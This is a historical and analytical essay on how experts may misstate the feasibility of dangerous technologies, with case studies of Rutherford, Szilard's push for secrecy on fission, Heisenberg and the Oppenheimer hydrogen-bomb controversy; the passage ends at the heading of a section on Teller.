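# When experts strategically misstate the feasibility of dangerous technologies

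## What counts as strategic misstatement, and how it can be shown

Governments deciding whether to fund, ban or regulate a dangerous technology depend on the few people who understand it, and those people usually care about the outcome. Some of them have told officials or the public that a technology could do more or less than they believed it could, to influence the decision. Historians and critics have made this charge against nuclear physicists, promoters of missile defence, biologists, manufacturers facing regulation and, more recently, both AI developers and people who warn about AI. The charge is hard to prove because it depends on what a person believed at the time as well as what they said.

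A feasibility claim is a statement about whether people can make a technology work, how soon, at what cost, who could do it, and with what effect. Suppose an engineer tells a defence ministry that a portable device for blacking out a city is possible, and that a national laboratory could build one within five years for $200 million, with the power out for a week after each use. She has made five claims, and she can be honest about four of them and misstate the fifth. If she said that any competent workshop could build the device, it would become a problem for the police rather than for diplomats, though the physics would be the same. Each claim also has to be refuted separately, since showing that the device would cost ten times as much does not show that it cannot work.

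A strategic misstatement is a feasibility claim that differs from what the speaker believes, made to influence a decision. It is an overstatement if the speaker claims more feasibility or danger than she believes there is, and an understatement if she claims less. Researchers who study large construction projects use a similar concept. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) defines "strategic misrepresentation" as the tendency to "deliberately and systematically distort or misstate information for strategic purposes", and counts it as lying. Bridges and railways are not dangerous technologies, but researchers have compared forecasts with results for hundreds of them, which is not possible for hydrogen bombs.

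Whether a statement counts as a strategic misstatement depends on whether the speaker believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying, which requires the speaker to believe the statement is false but does not require it to be false. A leader who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, has not lied even if there are none. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, even though the comrade happens to be there.

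Feasibility claims add a complication because experts usually think in probabilities. An engineer who thinks the device has a one-in-ten chance of working but calls it impossible has misstated her confidence. An engineer who has no idea but gives a firm date anyway is a harder case, because she believes the date neither true nor false. Under one definition of deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from Thomas Carson, she would be a deceiver if the date is wrong, she did not believe it true, and she intentionally got the ministry to believe it.

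### What it is easily confused with

If the engineer privately expects the device in five years but tells the ministry twenty because she does not want it built, that is a strategic misstatement. Several other things she might do would look much the same to an outsider.

She might misread a test of the power supply, conclude that the job will take twenty years, and report that. This is honest error.

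She might dread the device, spend a year writing memoranda against it, and end the year believing in twenty. This is self-deception, and there is good experimental evidence that advocacy can produce it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments, where organisers assign each side of a motion at random and give speakers fifteen minutes to prepare. Before the debate began, speakers were more likely to believe factual statements that helped their side, and more confident that their side had the better case. The shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures, and it persisted when the payment for accurate answers was ten times higher. The speakers showed this shift even though they knew their side had been assigned at random. A scientist who has chosen a cause and argued for it for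 a decade has had far more opportunity to persuade herself.

The engineer might say nothing because nobody asks. Silence can deceive, but on the traditional definition a lie needs a statement, and so does a feasibility claim. Secrecy differs from silence because the withholding is open. If a journalist asks about the device and the engineer replies that she cannot discuss it, the journalist at least knows that something is missing. If she instead falsely says that the work came to nothing, her answer is understatement, not secrecy.

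Finally, the engineer might truthfully tell the ministry that three prototypes burned out, but leave out the fourth, which worked. This is paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression" and distinguishes from both passive omission and false statement. Of the neighbouring categories, it is the hardest to separate from strategic misstatement, because every technical briefing leaves things out. The engineer moves from paltering to misstatement when she adds "so it cannot be done", a conclusion she does not believe.

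### Four types

Strategic misstatements fall into four types, depending on their direction and purpose. The quotes below are invented, and in each one the speaker believes something other than what they say.

| | Claims less than the speaker believes | Claims more than the speaker believes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants the technology held back** | Understating to delay it: "It is twenty years off. Spend the money elsewhere." | Overstating to get it restrained: "Any workshop could build one by next year. Ban it now." |
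| **Wants the technology to go ahead** | Understating to keep it free of rules: "It could barely dim a street. Why license it?" | Overstating to get it built: "One device would end a war. Fund it." |

Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a blog post, quotes the historian John Jenkin, who sees a "quite deliberate policy" in that dismissal. If Jenkin is right, it belongs in the top left. Critics of the X-ray laser, a proposed anti-missile weapon, would put its promoters' promises in the bottom right. Threat inflation, which means overstating what an adversary has or could soon have, often belongs there too, because the usual response to an enemy's weapon is to build one's own.

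A listener cannot tell from a speaker's aim alone whether to adjust the speaker's estimate up or down. A scientist who opposes a weapon may call it hopeless to discourage work on it, or imminent to get it banned. The same claim can also serve opposite aims. An opponent may tell funders that a weapon is "decades away" to discourage investment, while its manufacturer may tell regulators the same thing to avoid restrictions. One firm can also overstate feasibility to its investors and understate it to its regulator in the same week, so the types are better for classifying statements than people.

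### Why a wrong forecast proves little

A wrong forecast does not by itself show that the forecaster was deceptive. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the causes of bad forecasts into three groups: delusion or honest mistake, deception, and bad luck. Any of these can leave the same overrun. Feasibility claims can also change the outcome. If the engineer's "twenty years" discourages funding, the device may well not exist twenty years later. Similarly, a warning that brings about a ban will look exaggerated afterwards.

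One wrong forecast cannot show that experts misstate on purpose, but a large number might. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), the best-known attempt to show this, compared estimated with actual costs for 258 transport projects. Forecasters had put the cost too low in nine cases out of ten. The paper argues that honest errors should be too high about as often as too low, and should shrink as methods improve, but these errors were as large as they had been 70 years earlier. Optimism would explain why most estimates were too low, but Flyvbjerg and his colleagues thought it incredible that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without learning. They concluded that forecasters underestimate on purpose, because low estimates get projects approved.

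That last step is the weak one. A reply to Flyvbjerg in Access Magazine (2016) argued that planners do something more insidious than lying. They become convinced of a project and then subconsciously arrive at the numbers needed to justify it. The debating experiments lend this some support. The more experienced and successful debaters distorted their factual beliefs less than the others did, but they were no less likely to overrate their side's case, so practice does not reliably prevent the bias. Measurement is also disputed. Two critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, wanted to measure overruns from the budget at contracting, which would make them smaller. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that they wanted to know how well informed the decision makers had been, which can be judged only from the budget at the time of the decision.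 The reply seems right, but it defends their measure of the error's size without establishing its cause. The same paper attributes the error to "behavioral bias" and describes underestimation as both "deliberate and non-deliberate".

A long run of errors can show that a profession's forecasts are biased in one direction, but showing that a particular forecaster intended to mislead takes evidence about that person. A new weapon also rarely has 258 predecessors to compare it with.

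### Evidence of intent

Evidence of strategic misstatement comes in three kinds: a difference between what the expert says privately and publicly, a claim that changes when the stakes change but the data do not, and a later admission.

**The private-public gap** is the difference between what an expert says in private and what the same expert says in public at about the same time. Supran and Oreskes measured this gap in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017) by recording the position on climate change taken in each of 187 company documents. The same method would work for any technical claim. In the Los Angeles Times article *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), they reported that 80% of internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Of the company's "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of newspaper editorials,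 12% did so and 81% expressed doubt.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the study blurred two companies, Exxon and Mobil, which had merged only late in the period. The objection matters in principle because if one company did the research and the other bought the advertisements, neither contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that they had attributed every advertisement to its own firm, and they presented a 1983 Mobil report that discussed warming from fossil fuels and the restrictions that might follow. This answers the objection for the firms, but it doesn't show that any individual was insincere, because the scientist who wrote the memorandum and the executive who approved the advertisement may each have believed what they signed.

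The physicist Richard Feynman faced the same difficulty when he investigated the 1986 Challenger accident. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* gives two possible explanations for the managers' figure and does not choose between them. NASA's management may have wanted to protect its funding, or it may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean an almost incredible failure to communicate with its own engineers.

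Even what a person says in private needs careful interpretation, because people perform for colleagues too. In 1945 Allied intelligence held ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them as they argued over whether they had wanted to build a bomb for Hitler. Ryan Dahn explains in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) that the transcripts settled so little because they are incomplete and survive mostly in translation, and because the speakers were frightened men trying out different accounts of themselves. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they could have succeeded had they all wanted Germany to win. Erich Bagge called it absurd for von Weizsäcker to say that he had not wanted success, and denied that this was true of all of them.

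**A claim that changes with the stakes** is easiest to see when the data stay the same. Feynman found an example in the rules for the space shuttle's engines, where cracks kept appearing in the turbine blades of a fuel pump and the criteria drifted toward whatever kept the launch schedule. Civil aviation practice treated a crack as a failure and required test engines to run for twice the certified time. NASA first dropped the doubling and set a limit of 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. The later argument was that only a completely fractured blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

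Yet Feynman repeatedly described this as people fooling themselves. A change in an expert's estimate without new data is better evidence of bias than of lying, because being assigned a side is enough to change what someone believes. There are also innocent explanations: the expert may have seen a classified result, thought harder because the question had become important, or answered a different question, such as one about timing rather than cost. To rule these out, an investigator needs dated estimates of the same quantity by the same person from before and after a funding vote, and a record of any tests done in between.

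**Later admission** occasionally settles whether a misstatement was strategic. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl describe interviews in which planners, engineers and economists told the transport scholar Martin Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts to please an elected official. Such admissions are persuasive because they are claims against interest, meaning that the speaker would lose money, freedom or standing if others believed them. They are also rare. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl knew of no other study that had got such people to talk, and Wachs himself acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

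Many admissions do no harm to the person making them, and some are closer to boasts. After Hiroshima, a German physicist who had held back from building the bomb looked better than one who had tried and failed. Within two days of the news, the men at Farm Hall had agreed on a memorandum that differed in places from what the microphones had recorded, and Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* calls their account "self-serving". Bagge and a colleague later published a doctored version of Bagge's diary. The journalist Robert Jungk based a bestseller on what Werner Heisenberg and Weizsäcker told him, and later acknowledged that they had misled him. Heisenberg had at least warned Jungk, in a 1957 letter reprinted in part in the American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen?* (2008), that his memory might deceive him after so long. A person can also sincerely remember doubting a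 project he believed in at the time, particularly once it has become an embarrassment.

Where no admission exists, the accusation usually comes from somebody else, often a rival. In the ExxonMobil dispute, Supran and Oreskes pointed out that Swarup relied on a critical review without disclosing that the company had paid its author. Their own disclosures list support from the Rockefeller Family Fund and fees for speaking and writing about the study. Neither fact shows who was right about the advertisements, but readers can check the advertisements themselves, which carry dates and the company's name. There is less to check in the Farm Hall case. Dahn notes that Thomas Powers and Paul Lawrence Rose read the same transcripts and disagreed. Powers concluded that Heisenberg had denied Hitler the bomb, and Rose that he was as guilty as the worst of the Nazis.

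## Playing down the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1945

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester that people who hoped for power from the atom were talking moonshine. Physicists in New York who feared an atomic bomb later asked their colleagues to stop publishing. In 1942 Heisenberg told the German armaments minister that such a bomb was possible but would take years. Some historians believe that Rutherford and Heisenberg were both playing down a weapon they did not want built, and others think they said what they believed.

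### Rutherford in 1933

Rutherford's remark reached the public in several versions. In the New York Times version, which Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote in *Nuclear Fission*, he said people were talking moonshine if they claimed that physicists could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London Times version, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, lacks that phrase but shows that he was discussing the bombardment of atoms with protons, which he called a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy".

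These limits soon disappeared from published accounts. Nature's account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called hopes of power from the atom "the merest moonshine" without qualification. A one-sentence press cable to New Zealand went further. As the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) printed it, experiments "had proved to be moonshine" the hope that splitting atoms would release their energy. The Stratford Evening Post's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) put the same cable under the headline "Scientists' hopes blasted", and the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) used "A theory exploded". A reader in Otago would have concluded that atomic power was impossible, which Rutherford had not said.

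Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms with accelerated protons at his Cambridge laboratory. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the proton's own energy, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. With protons of a million electron volts, the experimenters would have used roughly six million times as much energy as they got back. Europhysics News (2011) points out that his moonshine remark is true of single reactions but not of a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others, so nobody has to supply the energy for every split.

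John Jenkin argues that the dismissal was deliberate. He thinks Rutherford knew there might be ways to harness nuclear energy, especially with neutrons, and wanted to "disguise and postpone" a devastating new weapon. Rutherford had certainly thought about the danger. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until mankind had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he reportedly approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, at a Royal Society social event and suggested that experiments on the nucleus might someday matter to the nation's defence.

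The Hankey story is the closest this case comes to a gap between what an expert said in private and in public, and the gap is small. Rutherford could consistently believe that nuclear physics might matter someday and that nobody could use it yet. The story is also a late recollection, which the writer Ronald Clark published in 1961 after Hankey confirmed it. Badash and colleagues could not tell whether Rutherford was chatting idly or revealing an intuition, though Hankey believed he was revealing an intuition.

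Rutherford's other private remarks match his public ones. In 1922 he wrote to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that atomic disintegration was no cause for alarm, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago on such an old planet. "I sleep quite soundly at nights," he added. After the moonshine speech, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard came to Cambridge to propose a chain reaction using protons and alpha particles. Rutherford threw him out, then complained about the idea to the first person he met in the corridor. His exasperation seems real, and it was justified, because the reactions Szilard had in mind were far too inefficient.

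Rutherford had expressed doubts before the danger grew. In the New Zealand Herald's *Radio Activity* (1914), he called H. G. Wells's fictional atomic bombs a dream of the future, because nobody had found a way to change the rate at which radioactive atoms decay. In the same interview he volunteered that a pound of radium emanation, the gas that radium gives off, would melt any container, and that with enough of it a heat ray might not be altogether impossible. He would hardly have brought this up if he had been trying to keep people from thinking about atomic weapons.

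The hardest evidence to reconcile with Jenkin's thesis is a lecture Rutherford gave in January 1936, which Nature printed. He told the audience that neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could find an efficient way to produce slow ones in quantity. Three years after Hitler took power, he was publicly pointing to the right place to look. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had by then shown that slow neutrons were unusually good at transforming nuclei, so Rutherford had revised his estimate to fit the data. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise says that he understood what plentiful neutrons would do but knew of no source. Niels Bohr was even more pessimistic that year, saying that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

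Rutherford left no admission, and he died in 1937, before anyone had discovered fission. Jenkin could still be right about Rutherford's motives, since a man can fear a weapon and be glad to report that it looks impossible. But there is little sign that Rutherford disbelieved what he said. If he hoped to discourage people from seeking a way to release atomic energy, he failed with Szilard, who was bothered by the moonshine remark and began searching for a chain reaction.

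### Keeping fission out of print, 1939 to 1940

Szilard soon settled on neutrons, and in 1934 he filed British patents on a neutron chain reaction. He later assigned the idea to the Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the plan. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the materials he was then considering.

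In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard, now living there, asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) quotes Szilard's recollection that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

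Fermi followed the ordinary scientific rule against claiming more than the evidence supports, while Szilard was thinking about what would happen if a chain reaction turned out to be possible. Szilard recalled that when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility", Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi's phrase was not a misstatement, but an official who heard only "remote" would probably have guessed a much lower number. Fermi's public caution looks sincere, because he played down the danger just as firmly to Szilard in private. He also went to Washington that March to brief the US Navy.

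By mid-March both men had found that fission releases neutrons, the first requirement for a chain reaction. German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the Physical Review. On 19 March, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi again for secrecy. He gave way because he thought the majority should decide, and asked the journal to hold the papers. Under the plan that followed, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

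The plan won more support than one might expect. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to support it. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and the editor of the Physical Review, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined. Bohr agreed, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought it would be very hard to keep important results from military experts.

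Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the pact. They had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, believing that an earlier letter from Szilard was a private venture he had since dropped. Joliot believed in open science, and his group needed credit for discoveries to raise money for industrial nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also doubted that everyone would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. The group also wrongly believed that the Washington group had already announced the same result in the American press. Szilard explained that the Washington group had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron, released seconds after fission, but Joliot still chose to publish.

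The next French paper appeared in Nature on 22 April 1939 and gave the number of neutrons per fission as between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper's honest error made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Within days the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and a physicist alerted the education ministry. By the end of the month German officials had met and decided to secure the country's uranium. The British government began trying to buy Belgian uranium in the same week.

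Szilard tried again in 1940, beginning with his own work. That February he finished a paper concluding that there was a strong possibility of building a working nuclear reactor, and he asked the Physical Review not to print it. Fermi and Herbert Anderson then measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Their result showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing them. When Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to keep it secret, and Fermi did. By the summer a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was screening all American papers on fission, with no government involvement.

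The graphite figure may have mattered a great deal. German physicists made their own measurement later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker's later history of the German project makes this seem less likely. By his account, the physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out that impurities had spoiled the German measurement, but Army Ordnance, the weapons office in charge, still preferred heavy water because it expected sufficiently pure graphite to cost too much. If so, publication would have corrected an error that at least one German had already caught, though it would also have shown that a rival laboratory had obtained pure enough graphite.

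The physicists in New York kept silent about graphite rather than telling the Germans it would fail. The Germans made that mistake themselves and could have corrected it with a better experiment. If Fermi had published a false value, he would have seemed to confirm their error, and he would also have misled the British and Soviet physicists who were passing over carbon for other reasons. But silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

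The physicists' intent is easy to show because they explained their reasons in surviving letters and telegrams, but the case lacks a false claim about feasibility. Szilard probably came closest to deceiving anyone when Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. There was no such effort, but Turner delayed publication. If this was deception, it was about who was asking for secrecy rather than what uranium could do.

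### Heisenberg and the German project

By the winter of 1941 Army Ordnance was asking whether its uranium research would produce a weapon in time to affect the war. On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg lectured in Berlin to an audience that included Bernhard Rust, the education minister. According to the surviving text, he said that pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would be an explosive of unimaginable power, though very hard to obtain. He added that a working reactor could produce another explosive, the element now called plutonium, which would be easier to separate because it differs chemically from uranium.

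On 4 June Heisenberg spoke to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and several senior officers. One of them, Erhard Milch, asked how big a bomb would have to be to destroy a city. According to a later recollection, Heisenberg said it would be about the size of a pineapple. Speer wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg saw no theoretical obstacle but thought production would take at least two years even with full support. The physicists then asked for so little money that Speer proposed more. When Speer asked again that autumn, they told him a bomb would take three or four years, and he gave up on it.

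These statements were broadly accurate. The American project took about three years from the summer of 1942, cost two billion dollars and was not bombed. To show that Heisenberg understated feasibility, we would need evidence that he privately expected a German bomb sooner than he said.

Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argues that Heisenberg killed the project from within by stressing its difficulties. The modest request to Speer is one of his better pieces of evidence. Robert Jungk had earlier given a gentler account, in which the German physicists held back for reasons of conscience. The February lecture is hard to reconcile with either account, because Heisenberg had no obvious reason to describe two routes to a bomb if he wanted officials to lose interest. However, he could not have hidden the plutonium route, because Weizsäcker had reported the idea to Army Ordnance in 1940.

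Heisenberg did shift his emphasis between the two meetings, from the explosive in February, when the project's future was in doubt, to the delay in June, when he was speaking to a minister who could order him to build a bomb. This is some evidence that the stakes influenced what he said. But sabotage explains the shift no better than a desire for steady reactor funding and a fear of promising a weapon he could not deliver. At Farm Hall in 1945, Heisenberg said that he and his colleagues would not have had the moral courage in 1942 to recommend employing 120,000 men on the work.

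The Farm Hall recordings are also evidence of how well Heisenberg understood the bomb. On the evening the Hiroshima news arrived, he at first did not believe it, and he told Otto Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He reasoned that the explosion required some eighty generations of fission and that the uranium had to be large enough to contain a neutron's random path through all eighty. This greatly overstates the amount, because a much smaller sphere loses many neutrons but keeps enough for them to continue multiplying. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), takes the error as proof that Heisenberg had never understood the bomb and so had nothing to hold back.

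That goes too far, because Hahn immediately reminded Heisenberg that he used to say 50 kilograms, and an Army Ordnance report of February 1942 had given a range of 10 to 100. Eight days later Heisenberg gave his fellow prisoners a lecture with a much better calculation. Powers takes the quick recovery as a sign that he had known all along, but a first-rate theorist who now knew that the bomb worked could have solved the problem in a week. Heisenberg also had little reason to feign ignorance that first evening, since he had laughed when a colleague wondered whether there were microphones in the house and said the British were not clever enough for that. The most likely explanation is that he had never worked through the calculation carefully, which is strange for someone trying hard either to build a bomb or to prevent one.

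Bohr's recollections count against the claim that the Germans held back. Heisenberg visited him in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, and said after the war that he had tried to raise the moral question of whether physicists should work on such weapons. When Bohr read this version in Jungk's book, he drafted several letters to Heisenberg but never sent them; his family released them in 2002. Bohr remembered Heisenberg giving him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could, under Heisenberg's leadership, to develop atomic weapons, with no hint that he and his friends were working in the other direction. Bohr was writing at least fifteen years later, and Heisenberg might have been afraid to speak plainly in an occupied city. But if Bohr remembered correctly, Heisenberg told a friend in private that a bomb was feasible five months before he told Rust the same thing, so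 his private and official statements matched.

Walker and David Cassidy, Heisenberg's biographer, both reject the idea that Heisenberg must have been either a saboteur or a failed bomb-maker. In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), Walker stresses that Army Ordnance had decided by early 1942, before the meeting with Speer, that the work could not yield a weapon in time. Officers and physicists made much the same estimate, so no deception was needed to keep Germany from an all-out effort. Cassidy's *Uncertainty* (1992) portrays Heisenberg as wanting above all to preserve German physics and his own place in it, and as using the uranium work to win support for both. Their reading explains his candour in February, his caution in June and the small budget without supposing that he lied either time.

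No admission contradicts them. The post-war story that the physicists held back was too flattering to them to count as a confession, and Heisenberg's early account claimed less than Jungk's. He wrote in Nature in 1947 that circumstances had spared the German physicists the decision whether to try to build a bomb.

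## Accusations on both sides over the hydrogen bomb

Historians have to reconstruct what Heisenberg told Speer from memoirs and recollections, but in the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the advisers put their estimate in writing. Critics later accused J. Robert Oppenheimer, who opposed the bomb, of trying to stop it by calling it impossible. Others accused Edward Teller, its chief advocate, of pressing the government to build a design when he knew the calculations behind it were shaky.

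### What the Super was

The "Super" was a proposed bomb that would get its energy from fusing light atomic nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, with an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. Physicists expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the day, and they knew of no upper limit. They had worked on the idea since 1942, mostly at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. By 1949 they still did not know whether an atomic bomb could start the reaction, or whether the reaction would keep going. The calculations were too complicated for their computers, and the only experiment that could settle the question was a full test. No one could say what a Super would cost or whether an aircraft could carry it.

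The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, then called for an effort to build the hydrogen bomb on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project. Teller and two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, also campaigned for this. The commission consulted its advisory committee of nine scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of the nine met in Washington at the end of October.

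### The 1949 report

The General Advisory Committee (1949) put its technical estimate in the body of its report and its members' recommendations in two annexes that were "not a part of" the report. In the body, the members declined to give odds for any particular design, but they thought an imaginative and concerted effort had "a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years".

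Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, signed the majority annex. They argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and concluded that it "should never be produced". Fermi and Rabi, who had argued over the phrase "remote possibility" ten years earlier, wrote the other annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. Neither annex relied on the bomb being impossible. The majority wrote that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon was feasible, which suggests they did not expect it to fail.

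The committee mixed the two subjects in places. The body of the report includes a passage on the extermination of civilians, and attributes the members' views "in large part" to the technical nature of the Super. The majority annex adds that it is "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". This is consistent with the report's estimate of a better than even chance, but someone who read only the annex would probably have guessed much lower odds. The majority did not hide the estimate, since the annex was attached to the report, but they chose gloomier wording where they were trying to persuade.

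Lilienthal (1949) passed the estimate on to President Truman in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*. The commissioners' memorandum he sent repeated the better than even chance in a list of "technical premises" and added that development would probably take at least three years. All five commissioners accepted those premises, although three advised against the bomb and two were willing to build it if talks with the Soviet Union failed. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

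### The case against Oppenheimer

In December 1953 the commission's general manager suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret information by letter. *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953) dealt mostly with his past associations with communists. One paragraph, however, reported that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds, "by claiming that it was not feasible", and on two other grounds. The same paragraph quoted the committee's better-than-even estimate, along with Oppenheimer's view in 1945 that there was "a reasonable possibility" of making the bomb. Nichols may have been suggesting that Oppenheimer privately thought the bomb more feasible than he claimed, since he wrote that the allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's "veracity". That would accuse him of strategic misstatement, but the letter quotes no claim of infeasibility to compare with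 the estimate.

Oppenheimer answered in a closed session the following April. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he read the estimate to the security board and pointed out that the report contained "no statement that it is unfeasible". He said the objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". He was right about the report's wording. The closest it comes to the charge is "by no means certain", which expresses doubt without concluding that the bomb could not work.

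Oppenheimer was a less reliable witness on other points. He had insisted that he opposed only a crash programme, but in the exchange in Time's *National Affairs*, the board's lawyer, Roger Robb, got him to concede that "should never be produced" opposed the programme itself. He had also testified that he did not know the views of the absent member, Glenn Seaborg, before the meeting. Robb then produced a letter in which Seaborg had told Oppenheimer, two weeks before the meeting, that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. These errors made Oppenheimer's opposition look milder and his committee more united than they were, but they did not concern whether the bomb would work.

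Support for the charge that Oppenheimer played down the bomb's feasibility to stop it would have to come from what he said outside his committee's official report. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the fullest account, quotes a letter he wrote to Conant nine days before the report. He was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anything but an ox cart could deliver it. He also wrote that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. So he was, if anything, more doubtful in private than his committee was in its report. Someone playing down the bomb to stop it would have expressed more doubt in the report than in private.

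Other opponents also passed up chances to make the bomb look worse. Robert Serber, a Berkeley theorist and old colleague of Oppenheimer's, was already convinced that the Super as then conceived would never work. But he spoke to the committee about a reactor project, and was pleased not to have to discuss the Super. If Oppenheimer had wanted technical arguments against it, Serber was an obvious person to ask. In December Lee DuBridge, another member who opposed the bomb, calculated that a Super would be two or three times cheaper than atomic bombs per square mile destroyed. This counted against his own case, though he thought the saving too small to matter.

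Galison and Bernstein's history also lets readers compare Oppenheimer's estimates with his position at the time. Some of the estimates below are his own, and others come from panels he led.

| Date | Estimate | Oppenheimer's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 1945 | At least three years' work | Pursue it |
| August to September 1945 | "Quite favorable technical prospects" | Do not develop it |
| March 1947 | No answer within five years | Uneasy support, at low priority |
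| October 1949 | Better than even chance within five years | Opposed |
| End of 1950 | Unlikely within five years | Put atomic bombs first |
| June 1951 | Promising, thanks to a new idea | Go ahead |

If Oppenheimer had been fitting his estimates to his aims, he should have been most pessimistic when he was most opposed to the hydrogen bomb. Yet he reported favourable prospects just after Hiroshima, as he was turning against it, and was pessimistic in 1947, when he reluctantly supported it. Only the estimate from the end of 1950 fits the accusation. Strauss complained at the time that men who had once cited moral objections were now seizing on scientific ones. But new calculations had gone badly that year, which gave them a good reason to change their minds. The panel that issued the estimate also included Alvarez and Nichols himself, who would hardly have helped Oppenheimer stop the project.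 Alvarez later claimed that Oppenheimer had duped him and that he had not understood the report he signed.

The security board's finding was narrower than Nichols's charge. As quoted in Time's *THE ATOM*, it found that until late spring 1951 Oppenheimer had "questioned the feasibility of the hydrogen bomb efforts then in progress". That was true, and by the autumn of 1950 most of his committee questioned their feasibility too.

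### The case against Teller

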